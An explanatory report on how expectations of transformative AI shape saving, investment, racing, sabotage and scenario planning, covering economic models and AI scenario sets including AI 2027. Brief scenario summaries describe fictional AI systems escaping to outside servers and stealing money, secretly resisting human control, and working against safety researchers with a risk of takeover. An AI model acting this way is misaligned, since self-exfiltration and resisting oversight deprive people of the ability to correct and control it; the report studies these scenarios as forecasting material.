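The parameter λ sets how strongly a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth. At λ = 0, every household gets the same amount of AI labour, which replaces exactly the work it used to do. At λ = 1, a household that is 10 percent richer than the others gets 10 percent more AI labour than they do, and at λ = 4 it gets 46 percent more. The total amount of AI labour is fixed, so one household can gain only if others lose.

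This creates a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Suppose λ = 1 and households have equal wealth, so that each would get one unit of AI labour. If one household cuts its spending until it is 10 percent richer than the rest, it will get 1.1 units. If they all cut spending equally, each will still get one unit but will have given up spending it would rather have kept. They would all benefit from an agreement to save less, but each would have a reason to break it.

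The competition raises interest rates because only capital counts towards the share. A household that lends money instead of buying capital gives up a chance to increase its share, so it wants extra interest as compensation. This compensation is proportional to λ, to the probability that AI arrives in the coming year, and to the value of all future AI wages. Those wages are worth so much that even a small probability makes a large difference.

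Maresca used two timelines for the arrival of transformative AI, one based on Cotra's forecasts and one on forecasts from the website Metaculus. The Metaculus timeline puts more probability on earlier dates. In the model, growth rises from 1.8 to 30 percent a year when transformative AI arrives. The table shows the interest rates in the first year.

| Importance of wealth | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
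|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 (no competition) | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| λ = 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| λ = 2 | 10.50% | 17.70% | 12.88% | 14.11% |
| λ = 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

The one-year interest rate barely moves without competition, because AI probably won't make anyone richer within a year. It more than triples when households compete, because they have to own their capital before advanced AI arrives. Most of the increase occurs between λ = 0 (no competition) and λ = 1.

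The same beliefs about AI can therefore lead to opposite behaviour. At λ = 0 households save less than usual and run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years. At λ = 1 they begin by saving about 80 percent of the economy's output. Maresca concedes that this is extreme and expects real households to respond much less. The high interest rates also depend on the assumption that bonds don't give households a claim to AI labour. If they did, lenders would need no compensation for giving up that claim, and the heavy saving would push interest rates down together with the return on capital.

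A later paper by Maresca reaches the opposite conclusion about interest rates. According to its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the rate on safe assets falls to near zero even as growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. The explanation, quoted in the newsletter The Breakdown's *AI could send interest rates higher*, is that workers who live on their wages and can't invest in risky assets save desperately before they lose their jobs, and all these savings go into safe assets. Maresca says the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". Both assume that people expect AI to take over most work, so whether interest rates rise or fall depends on which assets workers can buy.

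In the 2025 model, beliefs about AI change how much people save, but saving does not affect when AI arrives. Maresca sets the timeline outside the model, and households update their beliefs about it only by ruling out each year that passes without transformative AI. In the terms of the 1954 theorem, the response function is flat, so any forecast that was correct before publication is still correct afterwards. An economy that saved 80 percent of its output would presumably spend some of it on chips, and Maresca recognises that the model omits the probable effect of research investment on the pace of AI development.

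### When investment brings AI closer

*GATE* (2025), a model built by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a loop in which investment pays for computing power and research, which allow AI to do more of the tasks that people now do. This raises economic output, part of which is reinvested. Building computing capacity faster costs more per unit, so there is a limit to how much sooner extra investment can bring full automation.

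In the model, an imaginary "social planner" makes every decision, choosing how much to spend and invest to give a typical household the best possible future. In the standard version, the planner knows exactly how much computing power it takes to automate each share of tasks, so it can foresee the returns and invests long before AI earns anything. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. They explain that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, much of which AI would capture after full automation, so reaching full automation sooner is worth an enormous sum.

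GATE can also run with a planner who has less foresight. This planner considers several possible relationships between computing power and automation that look the same at first. All but one level off before AI can do all tasks. Potlogea and Ho gave the planner two equally likely possibilities: AI would never do more than 30 percent of tasks, or it could eventually do all of them. The planner learns nothing about which is true until AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. If automation then goes further, the planner becomes certain of full automation.

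They combined this uncertainty with a second change that made the planner undervalue research, as a company might when rivals copy its discoveries. Together, the changes reduced first-year investment in AI from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent. The second change alone had barely altered investment, so the uncertainty probably caused most of the fall. The assumption of perfect foresight therefore explains a good part of the 24 percent, though 15 percent is still far more than anyone was spending. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on all capital investment in 2025 (Wachter and Wachter, 2026, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*).

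The uncertainty in *GATE* can only make the planner too cautious. Full automation is always possible in the model, and the planner must give it some probability from the start. So no one in the model can build data centres for a boom that never comes, as the firm in the earlier example did when its customers stopped growing after one year. The model can show how doubt delays AI, but not how much investors might lose by being overconfident.

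Potlogea and Ho consider the standard version's growth of 23 percent in 2027 extremely unlikely, and they can't fully explain why investment is so much higher in the model than in reality. They suggest that companies might fear future regulation or taxes, or might know something the model omits. They still take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. Critics object that the model neglects robots and the slow spread of new technology through the economy, while some AI researchers find it too conservative because AI in the model can't improve its own software without a matching boom in the wider economy. Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts, not its own predictions.

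GATE also has no prices, interest rates or competing companies. It therefore can't show whether the investment would push up interest rates, as Chow and colleagues would expect, or how a laboratory would react to news about a rival.

### Racing a rival

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that gives every team a score of 0. A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

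Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The other team can overtake it by choosing a little less than s − Δ, and would then expect a score of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. It will hold back only if (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, so the leader can choose a safety of at most Δ/e without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 percent. If e is 0.5, the risk falls to 60 percent, and if e is 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution.

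The leader acts on the lead it believes it has. Suppose its real lead is 0.5, but exaggerated reports about the rival convince it that the lead is only 0.1. With e = 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the risk of disaster is 90 percent when it could have been 50 percent.

*Racing to the precipice* found that accurate information about capabilities also increases the danger. Suppose there are two teams with e = 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose safety of 0.5. If they know both, the leader's safety equals its lead, which is one third on average, so the average risk of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent. The information makes the leader safer only when its lead is above 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives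 a formula for each team's average score. In this case the score is half the average safety, so it falls from 0.25 to 0.17, and both teams would be better off if neither knew who was ahead.

Extra teams raise the risk of disaster because they shrink the gap between first and second place. With five fully informed teams and the same assumptions, the average lead is one sixth and the average risk is 83 percent.

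Later models reach different conclusions about information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing a risk of disaster. The firms can race for ever if the risk is low but will not race if it is high, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. This result may be compatible with that of Armstrong and colleagues. Teams in their model choose only once, so they can use information only to work out whom they must beat. Firms that keep choosing can also use it to check that a rival has slowed down too. Anyone deciding whether AI laboratories should publish their progress would need to know which situation is closer to reality.

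*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) collects replies to the idea of a race. One is that no developer would race ahead without any thought for safety. This doesn't refute the model, because its teams do value safety but still give it up, since a careful team that loses has no control over how careful the winner is. A stronger reply is that the race has no finish line. If AI systems keep improving, this year's second-place team may lead next year, so it has less reason to take a large risk now. *To regulate or not* (2019) changes a different assumption, so that the risk falls only on the developer that skips precautions. A careful developer can then survive a rival's disaster, so caution has a greater advantage than when one team's failure ruins everyone.

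A team may also race because it thinks it is the safest. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this "benevolent preemption" and attributes it to leaders of large AI laboratories. Suppose each of two laboratories would run a 10 percent risk of disaster if it took its time and a 30 percent risk if it hurried, but believes its rival would run a 40 percent risk. Each can justify hurrying because it believes it is reducing the risk from 40 percent to 30. In fact, hurrying has raised the risk from 10 percent to 30, whichever laboratory wins.

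### Sabotage before the rival succeeds

A government that expects a rival to win may try to stop the rival instead of racing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a country close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would invite sabotage such as cyberattacks from countries that feared domination. A country that foresees this has a reason not to try to build superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. They say they are describing a form of deterrence that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

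The threat of sabotage depends on how likely a government thinks a rival's project is to succeed. Suppose the government would lose 100 units if the project succeeded, and that sabotage works half the time but does the government 10 units of harm, including the risk of retaliation. If it thinks the project will succeed with probability p, sabotage prevents an average loss of 50p units, so it attacks if p is above 20 percent. A confident announcement could therefore provoke an attack that stops the project from succeeding, and developers who expect to be watched have a reason to make their project look less promising than it is.

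*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence might slow AI down but doubts that it would stop AI. If sabotage bought only a short delay and so prevented 20 units of loss instead of 100, the government in the example would never gain by attacking. The risk of military escalation also raises the cost of sabotage above 10 units. The paper warns that deterrence becomes unstable if projects protect themselves. If protection cut the chance of successful sabotage from one half to one tenth, the threat would disappear, and a government that saw projects adding protection might attack before it was in place.

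Both racing and sabotage make most sense if superintelligence gives its owner what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough to achieve "complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* points out that coming second is much less frightening if the winner gains no such advantage. In the calculation, the loss would then shrink from 100 units to perhaps 15, and sabotage would not be worthwhile even if the rival were certain to succeed.

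### What depends on foresight and agreement

In these models, beliefs about AI change behaviour whether or not they are true. Their accuracy matters when someone uses present behaviour to predict the future. For example, Chow and colleagues consider inferring from low interest rates that advanced AI is far away. This inference assumes both that investors' expectations of advanced AI raise rates and that those expectations are correct.

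Saving is futile in Maresca's model because all households start with the same wealth and beliefs, so they save equally and nobody gets ahead. Maresca notes, however, that the average household probably expects life to go on much as before. Suppose only one household in ten expects transformative AI, and these households save until they are twice as rich as the others. With λ = 1, they would get 18 percent of all AI labour when it arrives. They would also want to borrow from the others to buy more capital, and the interest rate would settle somewhere between the rates implied by the two groups' expectations.

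GATE has a single planner, so disagreement cannot arise in it. Real chip makers, power companies and laboratories may each be willing to invest only if they expect the others to, in which case expectations of either a boom or a standstill can be self-fulfilling. GATE's planner chooses the better of the two outcomes, so the model's early investment assumes successful coordination as well as foresight.

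The race model assumes that each team correctly predicts how much safety the others will choose. Benevolent preemption instead arises when the laboratories disagree about which of them is safer. If they agreed, the less careful one would have a reason to stand aside, as long as it did not care too much who won.

Deterrence requires the most agreement between the two sides' beliefs. In the sabotage example, the rival attacks if it puts the project's chance of success above 20 percent. Suppose the country thinks the rival's estimate is 15 percent, but the rival's estimate is actually 30 percent. The country continues the project because it expects no attack, and the rival attacks.

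## How scenario methods build in the effects of anticipation

A model like the sabotage example cannot run until someone specifies what each side believes, but a scenario writer can leave those beliefs unspecified. For example, a scenario may describe a government that restricts AI in 2029 without saying whether officials foresaw a danger or had just experienced one. It helps to ask who is anticipating what when judging how a scenario handles feedback from expectations.

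Scenario methods can build in anticipation in four ways, and a single project may combine several. A reader may change a plan after finishing the story. Characters may act on their own expectations, as when a company in the story builds early because it expects a shortage. The writer may choose a goal beforehand and reason back from it. In a model, the equations determine how much of the future the actors can see.

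### Changing the reader's mind

Herman Kahn, an American strategist at RAND, borrowed the word "scenario" from the film industry in the 1950s for his stories about how a nuclear war might begin. He wanted military planners to follow a crisis step by step and notice the points at which somebody could still have stopped it. If a planner then added a safeguard at one of those points, the war in the story would become less likely. A scenario like this can be useful because people act to prevent the outcome it describes, which is also how a self-defeating forecast turns out wrong.

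The best-known company to adopt scenarios was the oil firm Shell, whose planner Pierre Wack later described its method. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) recalled that business forecasts had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but that errors had since become more frequent and sometimes enormous. Shell's first oil-price scenarios reached senior executives by mid-1971, according to Harvard Business Review (2013). Around then, the project's head, Jimmy Davidson, brought in Wack from Shell's French company to get those executives to pay attention.

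Many scenarios of the time were one forecast with different numbers, such as an oil price of $20 or $40 a barrel in some later year. According to *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005), people sometimes call these "first-generation" scenarios. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* explains that Wack thought they were no help to managers because they present raw uncertainty and give managers nothing to exercise judgement on, so nobody acts.

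Wack began by separating what was uncertain from what was predetermined. Predetermined events had already happened, or almost certainly would, but their consequences had yet to appear. He compared them to monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Once it has fallen, towns downstream can expect a flood within days. In the oil market, some exporting countries with small populations already earned more than they could spend at home, so they had little reason to pump oil as fast as demand was growing.

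The team then wrote two families of scenarios. In one, oil became scarce and the industry faced a shock. In the other, the shock was avoided only through developments, such as a run of huge discoveries, that looked very unlikely once the planners spelled them out. This second family made it harder for managers to keep assuming that business would continue as usual. Wack believed that even a good scenario was useless until it changed how managers thought the world worked, so presenting the scenarios to them was part of the method.

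In October 1973 Arab exporters cut oil supplies, and within months the price had roughly quadrupled. Shell (2013) credits its scenarios with gains in the billions of dollars, because the company sold refineries and other installations or decided not to replace them. Economics Online's *The 1973 Oil Crisis and Shell's Scenario Planning* describes how Jan Choufoer, who coordinated Shell's refineries, used the scenarios to argue for more equipment that turns heavy fuels into light fuels, which customers would find harder to replace.

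It is unclear how much of this happened before the crisis. A refinery sold in 1975, for example, may have been sold because prices had already risen, not because managers had expected them to rise. Shell's account of its own success, given forty years later, attributes the gains to the volatile 1970s as a whole. Shell was also not alone in seeing the danger. Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* mentions a study by Shell's rival BP that forecast a supply constraint caused by the exporting countries' own choices.

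Others who know the method claim less for it. An article in *strategy+business* that admires Wack says that most companies, including Shell, find it hard to base real decisions on the stories they imagine. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, draws on fifty years of work with Shell and other organisations and says only that scenarios can help highlight opportunities, options and barriers.

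At most, Shell's scenarios changed the company's own exposure to the oil shock; they did nothing to cause or prevent it. They might have affected the outcome if they had persuaded people with more power over it, and Shell did use them to warn the British government of an energy crisis. *Ghost in a Shell*, a history of the scenarios, argues that besides being a management technique, they were part of a strategy that partly changed views on the future of oil, at a time when multinational companies saw themselves as sharing responsibility for the world economy.

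### Starting from a goal

In 1957, the French philosopher and civil servant Gaston Berger gave the name *prospective* to a different approach, in which people look ahead to choose a direction, whereas forecasters only extend past trends. He argued that the faster a society changes, the further ahead it needs to look, just as a faster car needs longer-reaching headlights at night. Bertrand de Jouvenel, who founded the Futuribles project in Paris, added that people can't know the future as they know the past, but that it is the only part of time they can change. He used the word *futuribles* for futures that could develop from the present.

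Michel Godet later turned these ideas into a procedure for companies and public bodies. Analysts list the variables that matter and work out which ones drive the others. They study what each important actor wants and who can put pressure on whom, then write scenarios and estimate their probabilities. The organisation chooses the future it wants only after these steps, and then plans how to reach it. Godet distinguished preparing for an expected change, which he compared to buying insurance, from acting to bring about a desired one. In both cases a belief about the future changes the organisation's behaviour, but in the second the organisation also tries to change the outcome.

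The Canadian researcher John Robinson proposed "backcasting" for energy policy in 1982. Electricity shows why somebody might prefer it to forecasting. If a power company forecasts high demand, builds for it and then promotes electric heating to pay for the new plants, the forecast comes true, but nobody has asked whether customers would have been better off with insulated houses. Robinson's version has six steps:

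1. Decide the purpose of the study, including its period and scope.
2. Turn the desired future into specific goals, targets and constraints.
3. Describe the present system.
4. Specify the outside conditions that the plan cannot control, such as population growth.
5. Work out a path between the desired future and the present.
6. Examine the path's social, economic and environmental effects, and revise the goals or the path if they are unacceptable or inconsistent.

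Suppose a government wants independent inspectors in every large AI data centre by 2032. Inspectors need two years to visit all the sites, so an agreement has to be in force by 2030. The agreement depends on devices that record what the chips are doing, and these take three years to develop, so the government has to fund them by 2027. If it is already 2028, the government has to change either the date or the goal. A forecast that inspection is 20 percent likely by 2032 would not have revealed the 2027 funding deadline.

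Backcasting has no built-in check on whether the path is likely. The plan above fails if another government refuses to sign, however carefully the planners worked out the dates. Such a plan affects the outcome only to the extent that the people who adopt its goal can carry out the steps or persuade those who can.

### Putting expectations into equations

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed cross-impact analysis in the 1960s because forecasters were estimating the probability of each event as though no event affected the others. An analyst lists possible events, gives each an initial probability, and then estimates how each event, if it happened, would change the probabilities of the others. A computer takes the events in random order, uses chance to determine whether each one happens, and adjusts the probabilities of the remaining events after each one. After many runs, the analyst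 counts how often each event and each combination of events occurred.

In an invented example, AI systems take over most AI research by 2032 with an initial probability of 40 percent, and major governments agree to limit the largest training runs with an initial probability of 20 percent. Automating AI research would alarm governments and raise the chance of an agreement to 50 percent. An agreement would slow research and cut the chance of automation to 10 percent.

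If the computer takes automation first, the probability of an agreement is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 32 percent. If it takes the agreement first, the probability of automation is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 34 percent.

| Which event comes first | Automation | Agreement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 40% | 32% | 20% |
| Agreement | 34% | 20% | 2% |
| Random order | 37% | 26% | 11% |

Both events happen ten times as often when automation comes first, because governments are then responding to something that has already happened, which is feedback from outcomes. When the agreement comes first, governments act early, but their chance of agreeing stays at 20 percent whether they think automation is near or impossible. The standard method therefore captures how events affect one another but not how expectations affect events.

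An analyst can make the chance of an agreement depend on a published forecast. Suppose governments decide before automation arrives, and a published probability of automation, p, gives them a 0.5p chance of agreeing. An agreement lowers the chance of automation from 40 percent to 10 percent, so the real probability is 0.4 − 0.15p. If an institute published 40 percent, the real probability would fall to 34 percent. A forecast of about 35 percent would match the probability that results from publishing it, and the chance of an agreement would then be about 17 percent.

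Modellers who build larger models of energy, climate and the economy must also decide how far ahead the actors can see. In a model with perfect foresight, a planner knows every later price and policy and chooses investments for the whole period at once. In a myopic model, the actors respond only to current conditions. If a carbon tax begins in 2040, companies with perfect foresight may stop building coal plants many years earlier, while myopic companies keep building until the tax arrives and then own plants that cost too much to run.

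The effect on early investment is easy to calculate in a small example. Suppose data centres may need 120 units of extra power capacity by the end of year 3, and each year's cost is the square of the number of units built that year, which makes building quickly expensive. A planner minimising expected cost would build as follows if the demand comes.

| What the planner knows | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total cost |
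|---|---|---|---|---|
| The demand will come | 40 | 40 | 40 | 4,800 |
| The demand has an even chance of coming | 30 | 30 | 60 | 5,400 |
| Nothing until year 2, then that it will come | 0 | 60 | 60 | 7,200 |
| Nothing until year 3 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 14,400 |

The planner with perfect foresight spreads the work evenly, while the myopic one builds nothing for two years and pays three times as much. The planner who faces even odds starts early but more slowly. It is the only planner in the table who can waste money, because if the demand never comes it will have spent 1,800 on unused capacity, while a planner with perfect foresight would have built nothing. At odds of 10 percent, it would build only 10 units in each of the first two years.

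A modeller who chooses perfect foresight assumes that investment will start early whenever the demand is real, while one who chooses myopia rules out feedback from expectations. Neither assumption describes a company that has read several conflicting forecasts and half believes one of them. In this example, what the planner builds also does not change when the demand arrives, whereas in GATE early investment brings automation closer.

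### What the characters expect in five European scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published five AI scenarios in 2025, each with two endings. The Centre's *The future of AI* describes two main variables: whether automated research drives AI forward quickly or progress levels off, and whether one dominant actor controls development or several compete.

These two variables come from a longer process called morphological analysis, in which analysts list the possible states of each factor, combine them in every way and discard the combinations that make no sense. The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and kept nine, each a yes-or-no question such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. These give 512 combinations. The team removed those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about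 ten stories, which it revised after comments from 20 experts.

The team discarded every combination in which the United States and China race for AI supremacy but AI never becomes able to automate AI research, which removed a quarter of the 512 combinations. It reasoned that AI would probably not become a national security priority without the rapid gains that such automation would bring. But governments can race because they expect a breakthrough, and that expectation may be wrong. The exclusion therefore leaves out every scenario in which the two countries spend heavily on a race towards a breakthrough that never comes.

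The stories contain both kinds of feedback, as the table shows. FrontierAI and EthosAI are fictional companies, and Nova is a fictional AI system.

| Scenario | A choice that rests on an expectation | A choice that follows an event |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | FrontierAI makes a huge training run because its leaders expect scale to solve remaining problems | In one ending, investors withdraw after the run disappoints |
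| Big AI | In one ending, the EU weakens new data rules because companies threaten to withdraw their services | The United States moves to restrict open models after deepfake crises |
| Diplomacy | EthosAI calls for a ban on more capable models because one failure could help terrorists build a bioweapon | Governments fund joint safety research after Nova copies itself to outside servers |
| Arms Race | China confronts Taiwan and the United States because it expects American superhuman AI | The United States tightens export controls after China steals its AI models |
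| Take-off | Companies automate their research because they expect rivals to do so | American officials join company boards after Chinese AI efforts consolidate |

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) tells its scenarios year by year, so readers can see which warnings the characters take seriously. In the Diplomacy scenario, a company publishes research in 2026 showing that one of its models nearly escaped to an outside server. Experts are alarmed, but policymakers pay little attention until late 2027, when an AI called Nova escapes and steals about $140,000. In one ending of the Plateau scenario, a company warns that hackers have removed the safeguards from its most capable model, and few people listen until the attacks begin.

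Warnings about a rival have a much faster effect. In Arms Race, projections that the United States could have superhuman AI before 2029 are enough for China's president to risk a war in 2028. His response makes the projections less likely to come true. In one ending, fighting over Taiwan disrupts the chip supply, and the Centre for Future Generations assumes that computing power grows more slowly as a result. In the other, the United States pauses some of its military AI programmes to avoid a nuclear conflict.

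Even in the story, though, the projections may not fully explain the confrontation. American intelligence has already found signs that China plans to invade Taiwan in 2029, so the fear of superhuman AI may only have brought the confrontation forward by about a year. The writers also assumed that governments would respond differently to the projections and the safety research, and they could have had governments act on the research and ignore the projections.

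Equations play only a small part. The team chose initial growth rates for the largest training runs to fit the stories, assuming 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off. The upper limits draw partly on the scenario AI 2027. If investors in a story became more hopeful, someone would have to raise the growth rate by hand to make computing power grow faster.

### A British set without a British response

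The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials five scenarios for the world in 2030. For the first set, begun in 2023, the office combined the two extremes of five uncertainties in all 32 possible ways. It removed the incoherent combinations, leaving 13, and experts voted for the final five. For the 2026 edition, the office scores six uncertainties from 1 to 5: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation.

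AI progress slows in the scenarios Slow Burn and Open Frontier, which both score 1 for capability. AI causes more disruption in Open Frontier, where cheap open models spread widely, than in Slow Burn. Progress continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, which both score 3. Workers mostly keep their jobs in Augmented Growth but lose them in large numbers in Transformation Economy. Take-Off scores 5, and its leading AI system secretly resists human control.

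The actors in these scenarios react mostly to events. In Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents lead to better technical safety and shared international standards. In Slow Burn, a market correction in 2028 leads to cuts in investment, including in safety research. Expectations matter most in Take-Off, where states act recklessly to avoid a permanent disadvantage, because even a small lead could leave an adversary "blind and defenceless". As in the European set, actors respond to fear of a rival, while officials and developers dismiss fears about the AI system itself.

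The British government takes no new action in any of the five scenarios. This is deliberate, so that officials can test their own policies against them. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025) gave the same reason for leaving government interventions out of the earlier set. The scenarios therefore leave most of the anticipation to readers, who have to work out for themselves what would happen if Britain saw these futures coming.

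The office recommends three exercises. The first is a stress test, in which officials check a policy against all five scenarios and note where it fails. The second is to imagine a shock, such as an agreed safety check that turns out not to work, and consider whether it would push the world towards one scenario or another. The third is backcasting, in which officials describe the AI future they want for 2030, map the steps back to the present, and separate the steps Britain controls from those it can only influence.

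A stress test varies the policy but keeps the five futures fixed, so it can show whether a policy would still work in the Take-Off scenario but not whether it would make that scenario less likely. This may be a reasonable simplification for most British policies, since the most advanced systems in these scenarios come mainly from the United States and China. It would be a poor one for an American official who could restrict the largest training runs. The office separately asks officials to consider whether a proposal makes particular scenarios more likely.

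### Stories without probabilities

Neither institution says how likely its scenarios are. The Brookings Institution's *The rise of the futurists* describes this as common among people who advise governments on new technology. They set probabilities aside and concentrate on what could happen and how serious it would be. The paper accepts that this avoids some of the errors people make with probabilities, but warns that the approach is still open to many biases and needs careful use.

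Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to imagine but less likely to come true. Suppose an arms-race scenario needs five things to happen in turn, and each has a 70 percent chance once the previous ones have happened. The whole scenario has only a 17 percent chance. A reader who found every step convincing might easily put it above 50 percent, and order chips or draft emergency laws on that basis.

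The selection of scenarios can mislead in the same way. The Centre for Future Generations left out worlds in which powerful open models are available and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because misuse is more relevant to policy. It says the omitted worlds are not unlikely. How often open models cause harm in the published stories therefore reflects the team's priorities and doesn't measure how dangerous those models are.

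One argument for scenarios is that a probability alone can hide the available choices. Suppose a health ministry is told there is a 30 percent chance that one foreign company will dominate medical AI by 2030. That number gives officials no reason to read their own contracts. If they work through a story in which the company doubles its prices, they may discover that hospitals cannot move their records to another supplier, and that a clause in next year's contract would fix this. The probability would then help them decide how much to pay for the clause. Sarma and colleagues observe that decision-makers have tended to underuse forecasts, and they recommend conditional forecasts as well as combining forecasting with scenario planning.

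There is little evidence that scenario work changes real decisions. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used its scenarios, and describes one health department project in detail. Officials there picked three scenarios with advanced AI, extended them further into the future and checked them in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. The Office explains how they adapted the scenarios but does not identify any policy they changed as a result.

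Laboratory studies can compare people who have done a scenario exercise with people who have not. In 2013 the management researchers Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported that students who had worked through scenario planning were less swayed by the wording of a business problem. This was a change in judgement during an experiment. To show that scenarios also change decisions, researchers would need to record an organisation's plans before the exercise and compare what it then did with the choices of similar organisations that had never seen the scenarios.

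## Anticipation inside AI 2027, AI 2040 and AI crisis exercises

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, published one future in great detail, with two endings, whereas the European and British teams each wrote several futures. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes an invented American company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and by September 2027 has an AI system that is better at AI research than any human. An invented Chinese rival, DeepCent, follows a few months behind. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI.

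### Writing one period at a time

The group wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then asked what would happen next, and repeated this until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again, many times. They wrote the race ending first, and added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

For 2025 and 2026, *AI 2027* mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, AI speeds up AI research in the scenario, so past trends are a poorer guide. Kokotajlo told Sun (2025, *forecasts vs. fiction*) that at this stage the group would stop writing, play out the situation in wargames and take ideas from what the players did. The group ran about 25 such exercises, and more than 100 people commented on the scenario.

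Kokotajlo finds that writing a scenario in chronological order makes him notice reactions he would otherwise miss. While writing an earlier, unpublished scenario, he realised that companies a few months behind the leader would call for safety rules, because rules would slow the leader down. In *AI 2027* the trailing companies do this in July 2027, too late to have any effect.

The method also makes progress look smoother than it is likely to be, because writers who choose the most likely development at each step leave out every shock with less than a 50 percent chance. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* gives the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30 percent chance. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 66 percent, and any of them could delay AI. Partly for this reason, 2027 was the authors' most likely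 year for AGI when they published, while their median dates were somewhat later. They have since revised their dates.

### Four decisions that rest on expectations

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain is building the world's largest data centres in late 2025 and has already spent $100 billion on them. Its leaders expect that automating AI research will put them ahead of China and their American competitors. The new sites will be able to train a model with 10²⁸ operations, 500 times as many as GPT-4 took. The leaders also make their next model, Agent-1, especially good at AI research, which helps make their expectation come true. By early 2026, OpenBrain's algorithms are improving 50 percent faster than they would without AI. If the company had waited for that result before building, it would probably have lost its lead, because its rivals are only three to nine months behind and are building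 too.

OpenBrain can build this early only if its investors also act on expectations. The writer Anton Leicht objected that investors and governments are gambling on predictions about AI and will want to see successful products as the sums grow. The AI Futures Project replied that private demonstrations would keep investors funding the work through the critical phase, which lasts about a year. It cited Safe Superintelligence, which was valued at $30 billion although it had never made a product. This example is weak evidence for a scenario in which annual spending on data centres reaches $400 billion.

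China's leader makes a similar bet in mid-2026. He has always been suspicious of software companies, but hawks in his party warn that the race towards AGI "can no longer be ignored". He starts merging the country's AI research under DeepCent and sends more than 80 percent of new chips to one protected site beside a nuclear power station. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's new model, Agent-2, and the United States retaliates with cyberattacks. By then the protected site holds 40 percent of China's AI computing power and is cut off from outside networks, and the attacks do no serious damage.

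AI 2027 does not say what would have happened if China's leader had waited. By August 2027 the acceleration is obvious to both governments, but his chips would still have been scattered and easier to sabotage. DeepCent would probably have been much more than two months behind, and OpenBrain could have paused for longer. So his fear of losing the race helps keep it close. Max Harms, another critic, doubts that China will clearly fall behind or need to "wake up". If he is right, this turning point would not occur.

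The Chinese spies also have to decide when to steal a model, since they expect to get only one chance. Agent-1 would speed up Chinese research by nearly half, while Agent-2 can triple the pace of OpenBrain's research. The gain from Agent-2 is about four times as large, so, ignoring the months lost, waiting is better unless they expect their chance of success to fall by more than three quarters.

A prediction can also lead someone to do less. Shortly before the model is stolen, an American official raises the possibility of nationalising OpenBrain. Technology executives who advise the President predict that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", so he only adds security requirements to a defence contract, and these come too late. After the theft he puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team. Here the story does show the harm of waiting for results,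 because the same staff might have prevented the theft if he had sent them in response to a warning.

AI 2027 writes out both branches only for the last decision. In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers find circumstantial evidence that the company's newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. A whistleblower leaks their memo, the public is furious, and the government sets up a committee to oversee the company jointly with its executives. The researchers warn the committee of a serious chance that AI will take over if OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4. Their opponents reply that a pause would give up the American lead, because DeepCent is only two months behind.

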